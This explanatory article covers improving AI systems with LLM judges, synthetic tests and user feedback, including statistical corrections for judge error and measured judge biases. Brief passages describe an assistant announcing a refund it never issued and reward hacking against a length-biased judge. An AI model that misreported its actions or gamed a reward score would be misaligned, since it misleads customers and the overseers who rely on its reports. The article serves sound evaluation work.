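# LLM judges, synthetic data and user feedback as ways to improve AI systems

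## How the three improvement loops work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in response to a prompt. Chatbots, coding tools and customer-service assistants built on LLMs are hard to test because the same prompt can produce different text on different runs, and a change that fixes one kind of answer can make another worse. So teams work in cycles called improvement loops, in which they run the system, measure its outputs with tests known as evals, change something and run it again. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) divides the loop into three steps: specify, measure and improve. Yan (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, compares it to the scientific method: a developer looks at failures, guesses at a cause, changes the suspected part and measures the result against a baseline.

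The measuring step needs a signal of which outputs were good. That signal can come from a second language model that grades the outputs (an LLM-as-a-judge, or judge), from test cases a language model has written, or from the product's users.

### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions about refunds. The shop refunds sealed goods within 30 days of delivery and faulty goods within a year. For each message, the assistant looks up the order and the policy, writes a reply and issues the refund if the policy allows it. A customer writes that a blender delivered 40 days ago has stopped working. The assistant politely but wrongly denies the refund, citing the 30-day limit instead of the one-year limit for faulty goods.

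Ordinary code can do much of the checking without a judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a frustrated customer who wants a refund. Code handles most of the checks there: whether the assistant verified the customer's identity, whether the database shows a processed refund of no more than 100, and whether the conversation ended within ten turns. Checking the database matters because an assistant can announce a refund it never issued. Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend trying code first in *AI Evals*, a guide based on their course for engineers, partly because a condition that code can check directly needs no human labels. But these checks compare an outcome with a known right outcome. Nobody has written down the right outcome for the blender message, which has just come from a real customer, so the check doesn't flag a problem.

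### Grades from a judge

An older way to score free text automatically is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. BLEU, designed for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, both work this way. These scores can be misleading because sentences with similar words can differ in meaning, and sentences with similar meanings can use different words. "You can get a refund for the blender" and "You can't get a refund for the blender" share nearly every word, while "We'll send your money back" shares almost none with either. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered such metrics ineffective for open-ended questions and human grading "exceptionally slow and costly". They proposed using strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 instead, and compared the models' verdicts and biases with people's.

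Much of what followed happened because labels from models cost far less than labels from people. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Older metrics are still in use. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists ROUGE among the standard scores a developer can use, though Husain and Shankar would keep similarity measures mainly for search and recommendation.

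A judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. For the refund assistant the prompt might read:

> You check replies from a shop's support assistant.
> The refund policy: {policy}
> The order record: {order}
> The customer's message: {message}
> The reply to check: {reply}
> Does the reply apply the refund policy correctly to this order? Ignore tone and length.
> Explain your reasoning in two or three sentences, then write PASS or FAIL on the last line.

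A script fills in the braces for, say, 200 logged replies, collects the last lines and calculates the pass rate. A developer then reads the failures and their explanations and notices that the assistant applies the 30-day limit to faulty goods. The developer rewrites the assistant's instructions and runs the same 200 messages again.

The prompt includes the order record because the delivery date is nowhere else. It covers one kind of failure because Husain and Shankar find that a judge with a single narrow criterion is easier to align with human verdicts. They also find that surplus context can make a judge worse. Worked examples help too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (Husain, 2024) describes a judge for the software company Honeycomb, whose assistant turned plain-English questions into database queries. The judge's prompt contained sample queries, each with a written critique and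 a verdict of good or bad in the style of the company's own expert. After three rounds of revision, the judge matched the expert on more than 90% of queries. Husain adds that this agreement rate was meaningful only because about half the queries were bad. If 95% had been good, a judge that passed every query would have matched the expert 95% of the time.

The prompt above produces a pointwise score, which judges one reply by itself. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two replies to the same message, perhaps from the old and new versions of the assistant, and returns the better one or a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quickly. Four versions make six pairs, and twenty make 190. Pointwise scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when the team changes the judge model. Pairwise comparison can also miss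 an error that both replies share. If both versions had denied the blender refund, the judge would still have picked a winner, probably the kinder denial.

A pointwise score can also be a number, commonly from 1 to 5. Husain and Shankar argue against numeric scores because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, tend to choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and need more data to detect a real difference. They prefer to measure degrees of quality by counting several yes-or-no checks, such as how many of five expected facts a reply contains. This advice suits a team looking for bugs. It less clearly suits a team improving the assistant's prose, because two passing replies can still differ a good deal, and a pairwise comparison would detect that difference.

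Either kind of prompt can also include a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is an example of a correct response; for the blender it might be "The item is faulty and under a year old, so a refund is due." Reference answers work well for questions with one right answer, but live user messages don't come with them. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and the same one can be used for thousands of different messages. In Anthropic's refund example, the judge uses a rubric to check that the reply is empathetic, explains the outcome clearly and is based on the policy the assistant looked up. The team then decides whether a reply must meet every criterion or reach a minimum weighted score. Some rubrics are written for a single request. Lambert reprints one for a prompt asking for five obscure museum artefacts, with ten criteria tagged "hard rule" (exactly five artefacts) or "principle"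 (informative, engaging language).

Husain and Shankar advise reading real conversations before settling the details of a rubric, because reviewers with a checklist overlook anything that isn't on it. In their example, a refund assistant passes cases to a human exactly as the policy requires. A reviewer might realise how much the handover frustrates customers only after reading several conversations.

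### Tests that a language model writes

A judge needs messages to grade. Before launch the shop has none, and after launch a rare case may take months to appear, so a language model can write the missing messages.

The team starts with seed documents: the refund policy, the product catalogue and perhaps some old support emails. It uses these to list the ways requests differ, which Husain and Shankar call dimensions. For the shop, they might be the reason for the return (change of mind, fault, wrong item), the box (sealed or opened), the time since delivery (inside or outside 30 days) and the customer's mood (calm, annoyed, confused). Each combination takes one value from each dimension, so "fault, opened, outside 30 days, annoyed" could be our blender customer. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. A filter removes the six that pair a fault with a sealed box, because a customer would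 have to open the box to find the fault.

Husain and Shankar suggest writing about 20 combinations by hand, to become familiar with the problem, before having a model generate the rest. Listing every combination and then filtering guarantees that unusual cases appear. Having the model propose combinations directly gives more realistic results but tends to miss rare cases. A separate prompt then turns each combination into a message, which keeps the wording varied. Simply asking for "test queries" produces generic, repetitive ones. A second filter can remove near-duplicates and messages that don't match their combination.

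For the test run, Husain generates only the customer's side of the conversation and sends it through the real system, which looks up orders and writes replies as it would for any customer. The blender message works as a test only if the test database contains a blender order delivered 40 days earlier. For longer conversations, a second model can play the customer turn by turn, which Anthropic describes as a common need for conversational assistants.

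Some generated tests come with an expected answer, which code or a judge can compare with the assistant's result. If a language model also wrote the expected answer, a person should check it, because the model may have misread the policy. Anthropic's standard for a good test is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The set also needs customers who are not owed money, because otherwise an assistant that refunds everybody would get a perfect score.

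The run cannot measure how often a failure happens in real life. The test weights the thirty surviving combinations equally, but one of them might make up half the shop's mail and another might never occur. Husain and Shankar also warn that models miss the quirks of specialised material such as legal filings and medical records, and write unrealistic samples in languages with little training text.

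### Signals from users

Once the assistant is live, customers both write the messages and react to the replies. They give explicit feedback on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a star rating, a correction, or a choice between two replies on the screen. Lambert shows a pair of replies that ChatGPT once offered him, which were so similar in content that his choice would have provided little information. Implicit feedback is whatever a team can infer from behaviour, such as when a customer rephrases the question, demands a human, writes again the next morning, or goes quiet. Yan would ideally design products so that ordinary use produces implicit feedback, since explicit feedback is less frequent and sometimes biased.

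Both kinds of feedback need interpreting. Silence can mean that the problem is solved or that the customer gave up. The blender's owner may well believe the false claim about 30 days and leave without complaint, so the log shows a short conversation with no sign of trouble. If the assistant wrongly promises a customer a refund, the customer will probably click the thumbs-up. For this reason, Husain and Shankar treat negative feedback as one of several ways to find conversations worth reading, and include some random ones in every batch. They also point out that a question such as "Was this helpful?" rarely reveals what went wrong. A correction to a specific fact is more useful because if a human colleague takes over the blender case and changes the recorded reason from "change of mind" to "fault", the team can see what the mistake was.

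As before, the team then logs conversations, uses feedback to choose some of the ones to read, finds a cause and makes a change. Anthropic recommends turning each failure that users report into a permanent test, so that the team notices if a later edit brings it back. To check whether the change worked, the shop can also run an A/B test, randomly assigning customers to the old or new assistant and comparing, for instance, how many write back within a week. OpenAI regards such experiments as a complement to evals for public-facing products and does not expect evals to replace them.

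### Why "which is better?" needs a task

Generated tests supply inputs, a judge supplies grades, and users supply real inputs with incomplete grades. Because an evaluation needs both inputs and grades, teams often combine these methods, and the mix changes with the stage of work. Husain and Shankar describe running a small, carefully chosen set of examples, often a hundred or more, before each release, using code to grade the results where possible. Teams rely more on judges for live conversations, where reference answers are usually missing.

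Which of the three is best therefore depends on the purpose. If the shop wants to find failures before it has any customers, it can use generated tests but not user feedback. To find out how many people it wrongly refused last month, it has to have a judge or a person grade a sample of real conversations, because invented messages can't show how often that happened. To find out whether customers prefer shorter replies, it should probably let them choose between shorter and longer ones.

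### Choosing a version and training a model

A team can use any of these signals in two ways. The simpler is to choose between versions of a system, which leaves the underlying model unchanged. For example, a team might test two sets of instructions, find that one passes 78 of 100 tests and the other 84, and ship the second if the gap looks larger than chance. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a good start, because early changes tend to have large effects.

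The other use is to train the model, which means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Here the signal usually has to become a score that a computer can produce for any reply, many thousands of times. One standard tool is a reward model. Engineers collect pairs of replies with a verdict on which is better, from people or from a judge, and train a model to give each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*), such that

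P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means that A should win about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then uses the score to improve the model by trial and error. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually learns a sensible rule. A language model's trials are its replies, which the reward model scores. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A judge with a rubric can provide the scores instead. This process uses more prompts than choosing a version does. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

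A biased signal can do more harm in training than in choosing between versions. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. More data averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. If the shop's judge slightly favours long replies, a team using it to choose among five versions might pick the wordiest, but training on its verdicts can produce replies longer than any of the five, because every update favours length. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Engineers commonly limit it by subtracting a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This limits how much the judge's errors can affect the model but doesn't correct them.

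## What statistical theory says about a judge's score

How far a judge's mistakes distort a pass rate depends on which mistakes it makes. A judge can fail a good reply or pass a bad one. Its sensitivity, written q₁, is the share of truly good replies that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of truly bad replies that it fails. Let θ stand for the true success rate, the share of the assistant's replies that really are good. The judge's passes then consist of good replies, θq₁ of the total, and bad replies that slip through, (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) of the total. Adding the two and collecting the terms in θ gives

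expected raw score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 as its running example. Suppose the refund judge has these values. If 600 of 1,000 replies are good, the judge passes 540 of them and 120 of the 400 bad ones, so the raw score is 66%. If the team then improves the assistant until 800 replies are good, the judge passes 720 good replies and 60 bad ones, so the raw score rises by only 12 points, to 78%, when the true rate has risen by 20. With this judge, the raw score is too high whenever the true rate is below 75%, and even an assistant that got every case wrong would score 30%. When the true rate is above 75%, the raw score is too low.

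The shrinkage alone wouldn't stop a team from picking the better of two versions, because a higher θ still produces a higher score. But the scores can mislead when a change to the assistant also changes the judge's error rates. Suppose a new version writes warmer, more confident replies but misapplies the refund policy as often as before, and the judge now misses more of the bad replies, so its specificity falls to 0.5. It passes 540 good replies and 200 bad ones, and the score rises from 66% to 74% while θ stays at 60%. A developer who sees only the two scores can't tell this from a real improvement to 73%, which would also have produced a score of 74% under the old error rates. Grading more replies wouldn't help, because it would only make the measurement of the 74% more precise.

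### Correcting the score with human labels

If the team knows q₁ and q₀, it can solve the equation for θ:

estimated θ = (raw score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the refund assistant, (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 gives back 60%, and (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 gives back 80%. The denominator is called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad replies equally often.

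The team must estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a batch of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. These estimates are uncertain, and dividing by J magnifies the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore attach a 95% confidence interval to the corrected score, a range built to contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. In their simulations, with 1,000 test replies and 200 calibration labels, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate except where the bias was small. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

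Lee and colleagues report that roughly 200 calibration labels narrow the interval to under ten points for a judge with these error rates and a raw score of 30%. That case is unusually favourable because the corrected success rate is zero and the interval can't extend below that. For the refund assistant's 66%, the same formula gives an interval about 17 points wide from 200 labels, and a ten-point interval takes about 570. Choosing which replies to label can also narrow the interval. When most replies are bad, the judge's specificity affects the estimate more, so the team should label more bad replies than good ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each to find a good split.

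A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those replies that people passed. For the refund assistant, that gives an interval about 14 points wide, which is narrower than the corrected one would be even if the judge graded an unlimited number of extra replies. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% for there to be any success rate at which the correction gives a narrower interval than human grading alone. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None of the seven was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closer ones. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

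### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the same labels. Suppose the judge passes 66% of 10,000 unlabelled replies. On 200 labelled replies, the judge passes 134 (67%) and people pass 122 (61%), so the judge's pass rate is six points too high. PPI subtracts those six points from 66% and estimates a pass rate of 60%. This doesn't require working out how the six points divide between the judge's two kinds of error.

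A refinement called PPI++ starts from the pass rate in the human labels, 61%, and moves it by a fraction λ of the gap between the judge's two pass rates, 66% and 67%. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for this judge is about 0.64, and it would be smaller for a worse judge. With the best λ, PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone.

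For a true success rate of 60%, the refund judge's error rates, 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the published variance formulas give these widths:

| Method | Width of the 95% interval | What has to match between labelled and unlabelled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 14 points | The true success rate |
| Rogan-Gladen | 17 points | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
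| PPI | 12 points | The judge's average error |
| PPI++ | 11 points | The true success rate and the judge's pass rate |

Researchers disagree about which method to recommend. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge that beats chance. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using a random tenth of the votes, between 40 and 50, as the calibration set. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be of much use on a scale from 0 to 100. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan-Gladen divides by J, which widens its intervals most when J is small.

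Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen because it can stay accurate when the calibration set and the test data have different shares of good replies. Suppose the shop built its calibration set from complaints, so that people pass only 40% of it. The judge passes 54% of that set, so it appears to score 14 points too high. PPI subtracts those 14 points from the judge's 66% and reports 52%, although the true figure is 60%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 60%, because it uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which in this example are the same for complaints as for other conversations. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true success rate of the test data at 50% and varied the calibration set's rate between 25% and 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

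Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies under evaluation, and they leave shifts to future work. A team that can draw such a sample should do so and use PPI++, because random sampling removes the problem that Rogan-Gladen solves. Rogan-Gladen suits a team that has to reuse old labels and has good reason to think that the judge's error rates haven't changed. With the warmer refund replies, they had changed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The judge's error rates can depend on the record of steps it reads, so a team generally can't reuse one agent's error rates for another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample. Where the calibration data doesn't cover the new agent, it recommends reporting a set of possible values instead of a single corrected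 one.

When labels are scarce, a little bias may be worth accepting. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled replies to estimate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the success rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. The result is biased if a range misses the true error rate, but it varies less from sample to sample. This method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all replies alike. A version that groups replies by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

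### What an agreement rate can't guarantee

Teams often cite a judge's agreement rate as evidence that it is reliable. For example, GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions that Zheng and colleagues used. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a high agreement rate guarantees little about whether a judge ranks models correctly.

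An agreement rate of 85% means that 15% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but those errors can be generous or harsh. Suppose assistant A has a true success rate of 60% and all the judge's errors on it are generous, so it scores 75%. Assistant B has a true success rate of 89% and all the judge's errors on it are harsh, so it scores 74%. The judge then ranks B below A, although B is 29 points better. In general, an agreement rate of *r* guarantees the right order only for systems whose true success rates differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 points here. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and guaranteeing their order would take an agreement rate above 99% for every model compared.

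This is a worst case. If the judge overrated every assistant by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that answered only 60% of multiple-choice questions correctly but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. So a mediocre judge whose errors don't depend on which system it is grading can be safer than a good judge that favors some systems.

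A judge's errors commonly depend on the system being scored when that system is better than the judge. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks both models against its own answers, so it marks a model wrong wherever the model corrects one of the judge's mistakes, and right wherever the model repeats one. Model A therefore scores 95 with 85 right answers, while model B scores 85 with 95 right answers.

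Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took Claude Sonnet's answers, simulated better models by correcting some of its mistakes, and graded them all against the answers of GPT-4, which gets 84% of MMLU right. The grades badly distorted the ranking. When Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% right, graded ten real models from the top of a public leaderboard, the order changed a great deal but wasn't fully reversed.

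### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

PPI removes this bias but requires some human labels for each model. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's success rate, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. In that case, 200 human labels combined with any number of judge verdicts give an estimate no more precise than 400 human labels alone would.

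The proof runs through ρ, the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores for the same replies. If the judge's verdicts are unlimited, PPI++ has a variance of

Var(true score) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where n is the number of human labels. Human labels alone have the same variance without the factor (1 − ρ²), so adding the judge has the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). Next, the authors use the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. What remains is to find the largest possible ρ² for a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

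For a given agreement rate and success rate, ρ² is largest when the specificity takes one of its extreme values. If the judge never catches a bad answer, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it catches every bad answer, ρ² is largest when the judge and the model have the same error rate, where it equals (2*r* − 1) / (2*r*) for an agreement rate *r*. This approaches 1/2 as *r* approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the multiplier 1 / (1 − ρ²) is below 2.

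For example, suppose a model gives 95 good answers in 100, and the judge makes 5 mistakes in 100. In the best case, the judge flags all 5 bad answers, and its 5 mistakes are good answers that it wrongly flags. Half of its 10 flags are then wrong, even though its agreement rate is 95%. Here ρ² is 0.47, so each human label combined with the judge's scores is as informative as 1.9 human labels without them.

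A better judge raises the limit. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's mistakes could multiply the labels by up to eight. The actual multiplier can be far smaller. The refund judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and the assistant is right 60% of the time, so the limit is about 4.4, but the judge's actual multiplier is 1.6. A judge with a high agreement rate may not help at all, as Husain's example of a judge that passes every query suggests.

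Dorner and colleagues then measured the correlation on real data. For MMLU they replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers, and for MT-Bench they compared GPT-4's verdicts on six models with experts' verdicts. On MT-Bench the multiplier came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On MMLU it was often well below 2, and it passed 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B, the multiplier stayed under the limit of 2. The results improved somewhat when they used the probability a judge gave to each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the multiplier for Llama 3 70B then rose slightly above 2.

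These models are long out of date, but the theorem applies equally to a 2026 judge grading a model at least as good as itself. The main way to avoid the limit is to find tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The refund assistant's job may be one, since a judge that is given the policy and the order record has less to do than an assistant that must find them and write a reply. A specialised judge, trained on plenty of data for one task, could also exceed the limit.

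### One calibration set for two models

Labelling a new calibration set for every version of a system is expensive, so a team may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them. If the shop does this with its warmer assistant, it applies the old specificity of 0.7 to the new score of 74% and gets a "corrected" score of (0.74 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 73%. The warmer assistant is no better than the old one, but its raw score is 8 points higher and its "corrected" score is 13 points higher.

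*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyses this failure. Dividing by J corrects the judge's errors if the error rates are right, but it also multiplies any mismatch between the models by 1/J. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the two models still share one calibration set, because the estimate is unbiased only when λ is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as Rogan-Gladen.

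His example uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on them was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration made the error much larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind, and its 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, excluded the true gap. With separate calibration sets, the interval included the true gap but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate calibration correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval started at 5.9 and so also missed the true gap.

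The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a calibration set, and checking whether the difference could be zero. In the biology case, this check would have shown the team the problem in advance. But it can miss problems, as it did on mathematics questions. The two models were almost tied there and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind Qwen with both judges he tried. The check also uses some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save.

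### Biases that more comparisons can't reveal

All the methods so far rely on human labels. A cheaper idea is to estimate the judge's bias from its verdicts alone. For example, if long replies keep winning pairwise comparisons, a team could add a length term to its statistical model and subtract the effect.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's bias is not identifiable without further information, meaning that verdicts alone can't separate it from the quality of the replies. Their model is the reward-model formula with added terms for length and position. Suppose a long reply beats a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1. The long reply may be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, or the replies may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. The same is true for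 a whole set of replies, because lowering the quality of every long reply by some amount and raising the length bonus by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every size of length bias fitted the data exactly equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. Software will still print an estimate, but it comes from an assumption built into the model, usually that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues found that this assumption can make results worse. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

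A team can measure a judge's length bias by writing the same content in a short and a long version and having the judge compare them. The quality is equal by design, so any preference for the long version measures the bias. Position bias is easier to isolate, because the team can show the same two replies in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026) finds in simulations that these swaps are necessary to separate a preference for a reply from a preference for its position.

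A team that can't control how replies are written can collect a few trusted comparisons and correct the judge's scores for length only if the correction doesn't lower agreement with those comparisons. In 6,000 trials with ten or more comparisons, Xu and colleagues found that this rule never switched on a harmful correction. But when length really was misleading the judge, the rule switched on the correction only 34% of the time with ten comparisons and 59% with forty.

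### When the human labels are wrong

Most of these results treat a verdict as pass or fail. Lee and colleagues extend theirs to graded scores by replacing the two error rates with a table that shows, for replies that deserve a given grade, how often the judge gives each possible grade. With six grades, the table is six by six, and the team has to label enough replies of every grade to fill it.

A more serious assumption is that the human labels are correct. If they aren't, sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with the annotator, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Suppose the refund judge were perfect, 60% of replies were good, and the shop's reviewers mislabelled one reply in ten at random. The reviewers would pass 58% of replies. Measured against their labels, the perfect judge would seem to have a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86%, and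 the Rogan-Gladen correction would change its accurate 60% to the reviewers' 58%. A team can correct for this error if it knows how often the reviewers make each kind of mistake, and if their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If confident wording leads both to make the same mistakes, the second condition fails and the judge looks better than it is.

Some questions may have no single correct label. Two reviewers who have the policy and the order record should agree on whether the customer was owed a refund, but they may well disagree on whether the refusal was kind. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares groups of annotators and finds that they disagree widely about individual items, and that this disagreement doesn't show in leaderboards with few models. A calibration set labelled by one group therefore corrects the judge towards that group's opinions. Lee and colleagues accept that where people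 systematically disagree, the right quantity to estimate may be the spread of their judgments rather than a single success rate, and they leave that case to future work.

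## Experiments that test judges against human verdicts

Researchers usually measure a judge's error rates by having people and the judge grade the same outputs. Most experiments since MT-Bench have borrowed from it, so its results are a useful baseline even though its models are long out of date.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Each question has a follow-up. For example, after writing a travel post about Hawaii, a model has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared the same answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included,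 the figures were 66% and 63%, and guessing would have given 33%.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other and still make mistakes. Suppose each pair has a consensus verdict, and each person departs from it at random about 11% of the time. Two people then agree on 81% of pairs, but a judge that always gave the consensus verdict would agree with each person on 89%, so the rate at which people agree with each other is not an upper limit for judges. Under these assumptions, GPT-4's 85% agreement with people means that it departed from the consensus on about 6% of pairs.

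GPT-4 and the human voters almost always agreed when one model was much better than the other, but agreement fell to about 70% when the two models were close. The average hides this drop, which matters for improvement loops because teams usually compare versions that are close in quality, such as this week's assistant and last week's.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the judges for two biases. For position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early Claude model in 24%. For verbosity bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answer longer but no more informative. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer 9% of the time, compared with 91% for the other two judges.

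### Position bias

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B. One test used pairs of identical replies, so any verdict except a tie had to come from the order of the replies. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the first reply minus the share for the second. No judge scored above 0.04, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible.

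Position bias has probably faded on easy comparisons but survived on hard ones. Zheng and colleagues reported that the judges of 2023 declared a tie when two answers were identical, but changed their verdicts when two similar answers were swapped. Order still affects newer judges. In August 2026, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked frontier models which of two research proposals experts would prefer, and reversing the order moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

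The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the replies, and to record a tie if the verdicts conflict. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised agreement with people for all five of Soumik's judges, but only by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one reply is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, the remedy lowered every judge's accuracy, by 1.5 to 11 points.

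The scoring explains much of that fall. LLMBar has no true ties, so each conflict counted as an error even though the judge had picked the better reply in one of the two orders. A team that expects few ties could send the conflicting pairs to a person instead. With a large test set, it could also randomise the order, as Zheng and colleagues also suggest, so that the bias roughly averages out.

### Length and formatting

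Longer replies are sometimes better, so Soumik used two sets of paired replies to find out which judges prefer length for its own sake. In 50 pairs, the longer reply elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts, and was about 2.8 times as long. In another 25, a complete answer was paired with a version cut to about 40% of its length. A judge biased toward length would choose the longer reply in both sets, while a good judge would do so only in the second.

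On the padded pairs, the scores ran from −1 (always the shorter reply) to +1 (always the longer):

| Judge | Preference for the padded reply | Preference for markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time. So the judges now differ in the direction of their length preference, and a correction that subtracts a fixed bonus for length would make Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts worse. Its −0.12 is a margin of only six verdicts in fifty, which could be chance, and a reader might well also prefer answers without padding. But it differs from Llama by 28 verdicts, too many to attribute to chance.

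The table's last column comes from a similar test of formatting. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose it 57% of the time. Two people is a small sample, but the gap is large. If the refund assistant's new version happens to use bullet points, it could beat the old one for that reason alone.

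Soumik recommends putting all replies into the same format before judging them, but the experiments did not test this. They tested changes to the prompt and repeated calls. Requiring the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the methods tested reduced the length preference for all five judges.

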